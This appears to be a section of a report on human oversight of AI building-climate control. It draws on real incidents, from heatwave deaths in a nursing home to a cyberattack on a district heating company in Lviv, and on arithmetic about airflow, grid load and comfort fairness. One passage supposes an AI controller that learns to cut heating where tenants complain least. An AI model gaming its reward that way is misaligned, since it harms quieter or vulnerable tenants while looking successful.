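Which decisions an auditor checks matters more than how many. The EDPS recommends checking more decisions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. In a chiller plant, the auditor could check the decisions on which the neural networks disagreed most and those that differed most from what the rule-based controller would have done. The auditor should also check a few at random, since the AI can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

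An owner who still wants a person to approve each decision can measure how well this works. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security screeners check and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. A building could likewise send its operators an occasional bad request, which a gateway would block even if they approved it. If they caught 40 of 50, $f$ would be about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89%. Bainbridge cautions that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so the system should tell them as soon as they respond that the request was a test.

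If only rare, serious actions need approval, an operator who gets three requests a week could spend ten minutes on each, or half an hour in total. That would give them time to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's, which the EDPS suggests for decisions that aren't urgent, and to ask someone in the plant room to look at the equipment.

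## When heating, cooling and ventilation are not low-stakes

Whether an approval is worth requiring also depends on $h$, the damage a harmful decision does. Most of the examples so far came from offices, where $h$ is usually small because an ordinary building cools slowly and healthy adults can put on a jacket or go home. In other buildings, the harm can come faster, fall on people who can't leave, or be permanent.

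| Building | What fails | Time until serious harm | Who is harmed | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Heating or cooling | Usually many hours | Staff, mildly | Yes, unless a pipe bursts |
| Home in extreme heat or cold | Heating or cooling | Hours to a few days | Residents, above all babies and people who are old or ill | Discomfort yes, heatstroke not always |
| Care home | Cooling or heating | Hours to a few days | Frail residents who can't leave without help | Often not |
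| Hospital isolation room | Airflow or air pressure | Minutes | Patients, staff and visitors | Doctors may cure an infection but can't reverse the exposure |
| Laboratory | Fume extraction, or the cooling around stored samples | Seconds for fumes, hours for samples | Laboratory workers, and whoever needs the research | Often not |
| Data centre | Cooling | Minutes to a few hours | Mostly people elsewhere who rely on the computers | Usually, but it can take weeks |

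These times are rough, and the weather can change them a lot. Real incidents give a better idea of the damage. The reported causes of those below are storms, heat, worn equipment, faulty software, attackers and human mistakes. AI is not among them, so the incidents are evidence about $h$ but not about $p$, the chance that an AI chooses badly. They are also among the worst or best-publicised failures of their kind, so a typical fault does much less damage.

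### Three days without cooling

In September 2017, Hurricane Irma knocked out the air conditioning at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home in Florida. WUSF's *Judge Backs Revoking Nursing Home License After Irma Deaths* (2018) reports that the home tried portable coolers and fans. Temperatures on the second floor still passed 100 °F (about 38 °C), according to CBS Miami's *Judge Backs Revoking Hollywood Nursing Home License After Irma Deaths*. Authorities attributed as many as 12 deaths to the heat. Mary Li Creasy, the judge in the home's licence case, found clear evidence for nine of them, according to WLRN (2019).

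The failure was slow, with residents beginning to die three days after the storm passed, while a fully functional hospital stood across the street, the Associated Press reports. Having days to respond wasn't enough here, although the argument for letting AI act alone relies on slow failures giving people time to respond. The Florida Agency for Health Care Administration's *Emergency Suspension Order* (2017) found that the home had failed to keep conditions safe and to evacuate in time. The state later revoked the home's licence, and Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, LLC vs Agency for Health Care Administration* (2020).

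The missing safeguard was a rule requiring evacuation above a set temperature. For example, a home could call an engineer when any bedroom has been above 27 °C for two hours, and start moving residents at 29 °C even if the engineer expects a quick repair. A doctor should choose the actual numbers. The usual protections for an automated controller would have done little, because neither setpoint limits nor an override can cool a building whose air conditioning has stopped. A care home's fallback has to include somewhere else to take residents, and even that can fail if the same event hits the other place. The storm cut power to 245 nursing homes, according to WUSF, so a home that planned to send its residents to a nearby one might have found that it had no power either.

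An older person who lives alone has no staff to make decisions about cooling, and may not notice how hot the room has become. If an AI controls the cooling in their home, an alert on the resident's own phone is a weak safeguard. The alert should also go to a relative, a neighbour or a monitoring service that will send someone.

### Air that a thermometer can't check

A hospital keeps the air pressure in an isolation room for infectious patients slightly below that of the corridor, so air flows into the room when the door opens. If the extract fan slows too much, the flow can reverse within seconds, while the room temperature barely changes.

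The room also needs a strong flow of clean air to remove germs. If the air is well mixed and the source has gone, the share of airborne particles left after $t$ hours is $e^{-nt}$, where $n$ is the number of times an hour that clean air replaces the room's volume. The time needed to remove 99% of them is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{n} \approx \frac{4.6}{n}$$

Removing 99% of the airborne particles from a room takes 23 minutes at 12 air changes an hour and 46 minutes at 6. Suppose an AI halves the airflow whenever an occupancy sensor detects that a room is empty, which is a sensible way to save energy in a meeting room. In an isolation room, the AI would cut the airflow just after an infectious patient had left, when the air most needs clearing. A cleaner who waited the usual 23 minutes would then enter with about 10% of the particles still in the air, instead of 1%.

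The best-documented harm of this kind comes from operating theatres. In 2019, Seattle Children's Hospital linked infections with *Aspergillus*, a common mould, to inadequate air filtration. The Associated Press reports that seven patients had fallen ill since summer 2018, one of whom died. Another seven had fallen ill between 2001 and 2014, and five of them died. The hospital had thought these earlier cases were isolated. By 2020, the total was 14 infections and seven deaths, according to The Columbian. The hospital had by then installed a new air-handling unit and finer filters, but the mould reappeared.

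An earlier hospital study, *Outbreak of invasive Aspergillus infection in surgical patients*, shows why such faults are hard to find. All six infected patients had been in the operating theatre within a single 12-day period. In many of the operating rooms, the share of larger particles in the air had risen between threefold and a thousandfold. Investigators put a small camera into the ducts and found damp, contaminated insulation downstream of the final filters. An alarm on the filters would not have detected this, because the air picked up the mould after passing through them. The researchers found no further infections of this kind after the hospital repaired the system.

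Neither hospital's temperature readings would have revealed the problem. Both lacked regular testing of the air that reached patients and someone to compare infections across months and years. An AI that reduces airflow to save energy in such a hospital would get good results on every quantity it measures, and the harm could appear weeks later in a patient's blood test.

Laboratories have a similar problem, though these examples are only illustrations. A fume cupboard protects the person using it by drawing air away from their face. An AI that doesn't control the cupboard can still interfere with it by closing the dampers that bring fresh air into the room. The extract fan then has less air to draw on, and vapour can escape within seconds. Harm to stored samples takes longer. Laboratory freezers give off heat, so if the cooling in the freezer room stops on a Saturday, the freezers have to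 work harder until some of them fail. If nobody notices until Monday, ten years of samples may be permanently lost.

### How far the damage from a data centre spreads

On 19 July 2022, London reached 40 °C for the first time, and both data centres serving Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals failed. Each was meant to take over if the other broke down. The trust's own review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), gives a timeline for the data centre at Guy's:

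| Time | What happened at Guy's |
|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26 °C |
| 12:18 | The first cooling unit shuts down |
| 12:50 | The air conditioning fails, amid 17 shutdowns in about 40 minutes |
| 14:10 | An engineer starts cooling the condensers by hand, with the room at 45 °C |
| 14:16 | The room reaches 50.3 °C, against a normal 20 °C or so |

The room warmed by 24.3 °C in 2 hours and 47 minutes, or about 0.7 °C every five minutes. That is roughly 17 times as fast as the well-insulated office modelled earlier cools when its heating fails on a freezing day.

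The failure disrupted 371 IT systems. Doctors couldn't open patient records, and staff ordered tests on paper. Over the next two weeks, the hospitals admitted only 71% of the usual number of patients for planned surgery, and it took several weeks to restore nearly all the systems. By January 2023, the review had found one case of moderate harm and none of serious harm. There were also 20 incidents of low harm. Patient Safety Learning reports that the moderate case was a patient who couldn't have a pancreas transplant because staff couldn't monitor vital signs safely. The patient later had a successful operation. With so many systems down, the harm could easily have been worse, and the review credits the staff for limiting it.

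Guy's and St Thomas' blame a combination of poor cooling systems, old equipment, confused responsibilities and a slow response on the day. Several details matter for anyone who plans to rely on automatic limits and fallbacks:

- The two sites were close enough to share a heatwave, so the event that disabled one also disabled its backup.
- Equipment at St Thomas' failed when the room was at about 36 °C, below the manufacturer's limit of 40 °C. The review suspects a mix of age, heat and dry air. An automatic limit copied from the manual would have been too loose.
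- The remote monitoring for St Thomas' ran on the storage system it was supposed to protect. The connection dropped at 13:28, and the email alerts stopped at 14:16.
- The air conditioning at Guy's had coped with 38 °C in 2019. That was weak evidence about 40 °C.
- Staff planned to hose down the cooling units at St Thomas', but a hose connector was broken. At Guy's, they had trouble finding a water supply.

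The people in charge had also been warned. In 2018 a contractor had recommended moving the condensers at St Thomas', and a request for £195,000 to replace the air conditioning at Guy's was still awaiting approval on the day it failed. A controller that reported how close the plant was to its maximum capacity might have strengthened the request, but someone would still have had to approve it.

Hospital cooling failed again in June 2026, when several chillers broke down during a heatwave at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, raising temperatures in operating theatres, heart-treatment rooms and scanning areas (Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust, 2026). The chillers were running the next day, but the trust said the heat was slowing the return to normal temperatures, and it kept some planned care on hold. It ended the emergency three days after declaring it, once engineers had restored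 full cooling. An owner estimating the damage from a failure should therefore count the time until the rooms are usable, which may be days after the fallback starts.

A cooling failure in a data centre can matter even when very few people are in the building. CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs on a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago. In November 2025, staff and contractors there didn't follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME says that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers then failed. The failure stopped trading in products ranging from gold to interest rates for more than ten hours.

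CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because the information it had pointed to a short outage. It might have known more. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that the data center's operator first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 am Chicago time. The exchange's email announcing the halt, which Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) quote, went out more than 16 hours later, at 8:41 pm. The missing safeguard was a rule for switching that didn't depend on anyone's guess about the repair, such as moving to the backup if cooling hasn't recovered after 30 minutes. Switching an exchange is risky and expensive, so there is a case for waiting, but it's easier to weigh that in advance than at night during an emergency.

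People were in full control at CyrusOne, and they caused the fault and then made it worse. Human control therefore doesn't guarantee safety in the buildings where the stakes are highest, though that doesn't make AI control safer.

### One fault in thousands of buildings

Each failure described so far began at a single site. With connected controllers, the same fault can affect many buildings at once.

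Suppose 10,000 homes each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their heating on a given winter night. On average, ten homes go cold each night, and local engineers can repair ten boilers in a day. Now suppose the homes share one cloud service, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each night of failing in a way that stops the heating in all of them. The average is still ten cold homes a night, but now all 10,000 go cold together about one night in 1,000. If engineers have to visit each home and can manage 200 a day, the last household waits 50 days. A repair over the internet would be much faster, provided the equipment can still receive it.

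In December 2015, the maker of the Nest smart thermostat sent its customers a software update, version 5.1.3, with a bug that "didn't show up for about two weeks", co-founder Matt Rogers said in a statement quoted by The Register (2016). In January, thermostats stopped responding and their batteries ran down, so some homes lost their heating. The fault was an ordinary software bug, although the product is known for learning its owners' habits. The company didn't say how many customers the bug affected. Green Building Advisor notes the danger to older and ill people, and to unoccupied second homes where pipes could freeze.

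Nest also sent out the repair automatically, according to eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016). Automatic updates can spread a fix as quickly as a fault, which is an advantage over visiting every home. But a thermostat with a flat battery may not be able to download the fix, and The Register describes owners facing a long process to get theirs working.

A gradual release helps only if it is slow compared with the bug. Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history* says that some updates may now take a few weeks to reach every connected thermostat. Assume that a release spreads evenly over 21 days and that each device fails 14 days after it receives the update. When the first one fails, the share of devices that already have the bug is

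$$\frac{14}{21} \approx 67\%$$

If the company had instead given the update to 1% of homes and waited four weeks, the bug would have appeared in that 1%. Waiting this long would also delay security fixes, so a company needs a faster route for those. A home could also have a simple backup thermostat, wired directly to the boiler, that turns the heating on below 10 °C regardless of what the smart thermostat does.

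Attackers can exploit the same connections. In January 2024, they disrupted a district heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv during sub-zero weather. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) reports that the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to recover. Ukraine's security service gave The Record a much smaller figure of "more than 600 households", whereas 600 apartment buildings could hold tens of thousands of people.

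The attackers made the heating controllers report false measurements, which caused the system to run incorrectly. They also replaced the controllers' software with a version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on, so the operators could no longer see what was happening. The false measurements would have misled both an AI using them and a person approving its decisions. Graham and colleagues point out that the company hadn't properly separated the parts of its network, which let the attackers reach the controllers, and that it lacked monitoring designed for this kind of equipment. A few thermometers in the apartment buildings, reporting by a separate route, would also have shown that the readings were false.

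### When the grid needs the cooling

On a hot day in August 2022, after a power plant had gone offline, Xcel Energy deliberately locked about 22,000 smart thermostats in Colorado for hours. The company pays customers to let it adjust their thermostats when electricity is short, with a 100-dollar credit for joining and 25 dollars a year, according to WPXI. In Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, one customer said that such adjustments could normally be overridden, but this time the thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). Others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C). Weak air conditioners could explain some of the difference, since a locked setpoint doesn't guarantee the room temperature.

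Xcel pointed out that the programme is voluntary. KNSI (2022) reports that this was the first such emergency since the programme began, so for years customers had always been able to override the system. KNSI puts enrolment at about 45,600 and WPXI puts it at 22,000, so either about half the members lost control or all of them did.

The accounts describe a command from the utility and don't mention AI. The missing safeguard was an exception for people whom the heat could harm. Letting everyone override the command would partly defeat its purpose, because if too many people did so, the grid might fail and nobody would have cooling. A better compromise would be to unlock any thermostat once the room reaches, say, 28 °C, and exempt households that have registered a medical need.

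Switching many air conditioners together can also strain the grid it is meant to help. Suppose that each of 22,000 air conditioners uses 3 kilowatts while running and that, on a hot afternoon, each runs half the time. Because they start and stop at different moments, their combined demand is steady:

$$22{,}000 \times 3 \text{ kW} \times 0.5 = 33 \text{ MW}$$

The utility then holds them all back for two hours, and the homes warm up. When it releases them at the same moment, every home is too warm and every air conditioner starts:

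$$22{,}000 \times 3 \text{ kW} = 66 \text{ MW}$$

Demand is now 33 megawatts higher than before the emergency and stays high until the homes have cooled. A power system the size of Colorado's can absorb that. If a million homes were on one service, by the same arithmetic demand would rise by 1,500 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, within a minute or so.

Releasing the 22,000 homes in random order over two hours would add only about 183 air conditioners, or 0.55 megawatts, each minute. The last households would wait two hours longer in the heat, so those with medical needs should come first. AI controllers could cause the same jump without any emergency. If thousands of buildings run the same software and receive the same price forecast, they may all start cooling when the cheap rate begins at 9 pm. Each decision would be sensible for its building and well within that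 building's limits, and no one approving decisions for a single building could see the problem.

### Sensors, tenants and unequal comfort

Climate control can also affect people's rights in an ordinary building, where nobody is in physical danger.

The carbon dioxide sensors in many ventilation systems can also show when someone is in a room. A seated adult breathes out roughly 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. In a one-person office that gets 10 litres of outdoor air a second, the concentration eventually rises by

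$$\frac{0.005}{10} = 0.0005 = 500 \text{ parts per million}$$

In a one-person office holding 30 cubic metres of air, the carbon dioxide level rises by nearly 50 parts per million in the first five minutes after the person arrives and falls at a similar rate after they leave. Anyone with a log of readings taken every five minutes can therefore tell, to within perhaps ten minutes, when that person arrived, went to lunch and went home. In an open-plan office, the same sensor gives only a rough count of the people there. With a sensor under each desk, an employer who knows who sits where could again identify individuals.

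The ventilation system needs occupancy readings for only a few minutes. The risk comes from keeping them, because a manager who suspects someone of leaving early could look them up months later. Once the employer can link the readings to a person, they are personal data under the GDPR. A building owner can avoid most of the problem by using counts for whole zones, deleting the detailed readings within a day and giving managers no access to them. Deleting readings conflicts with keeping detailed logs, which help investigators find out why an AI made a mistake. However, the log could keep the command and the zone's temperature for a year without keeping a record of who was in the room.

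Heating limits on particular tenants raise a different question. The Colorado customers had agreed to theirs, and could leave the programme. A tenant whose landlord installs an AI controller may have no such choice, and even a limit that is the same for everyone can treat people very differently. In steady conditions, the heat a flat needs is

$$P = H\,(T_{in} - T_{out})$$

where $H$ is the heat it loses for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. Suppose a flat in the middle of the block loses 60 watts per degree and a corner flat, with more outside wall, loses 100. To save energy, the AI caps every flat at 1,200 watts. When it is 0 °C outside, the middle flat can stay at 20 °C, but the corner flat gets no warmer than 12 °C. Both tenants have the same limit, and one of them may become ill. A limit on temperature would treat them more equally than a limit on energy.

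The controller could also learn to favour some tenants without anyone telling it to. If its reward subtracts points for complaints, it will save energy where people complain least. Some of those people may be comfortable, but others may not speak the app's language or may fear annoying the landlord.

Even in one room with one temperature, people are not equally comfortable. Age, illness, clothing, body size and how much someone moves all affect how warm they feel. Take nine people in an office, six of whom would like 21 °C, two 23 °C and one 25 °C. A controller that tries to keep the average squared error as small as possible will choose the mean:

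$$\frac{6 \times 21 + 2 \times 23 + 25}{9} \approx 21.9 \text{ °C}$$

The person who would like 25 °C is then about 3 degrees too cold. A controller designed to keep the worst-off person as comfortable as possible will set the temperature to 23 °C, which leaves nobody more than 2 degrees from what they want but makes six people too warm. Choosing between these settings is a value judgment, and whoever wrote the reward has already made it, perhaps without noticing, by deciding how much one person's comfort should count against a small inconvenience to six.

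An hour at 21.9 °C does nobody much harm, but someone who finds that temperature too cold is cold every day, and an average comfort score doesn't show this. Average votes improved in the Yokohama trial, for instance, but one person could still have been worse off. If that person has a medical condition, the employer may have a legal duty to adjust the workplace. A small heater at their desk, or a desk in a warmer corner, will usually solve the problem more cheaply than a better algorithm, as long as the person can ask for it without having to dispute the software's decisions.

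### The same command in different rooms

The stakes of automated climate control depend on what a decision changes and who is exposed to it, so the label "building control" is a poor guide to them. If an AI slows a fan by 30% for an hour in an office lobby, it saves a little electricity and nobody notices. The same command can let infected air from an isolation room into a corridor, or expose someone in a laboratory to fumes, though the software and the energy saving could be identical in all three places.

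The type of building is a better guide, but still a rough one. A hospital has offices as well as wards, and even in an ordinary building, one decision among thousands can be dangerous, such as whether to keep the heating on in a caretaker's flat over a holiday.

The people exposed can also change within a day. A city library is normally about as low-stakes as an office, but in a heatwave the city may open it as a cooling centre, and by afternoon it is full of older people whose homes are too hot. The AI still has the same permissions as the day before, and its plan for the day may let the reading room warm up at 5 pm, when electricity is most expensive.
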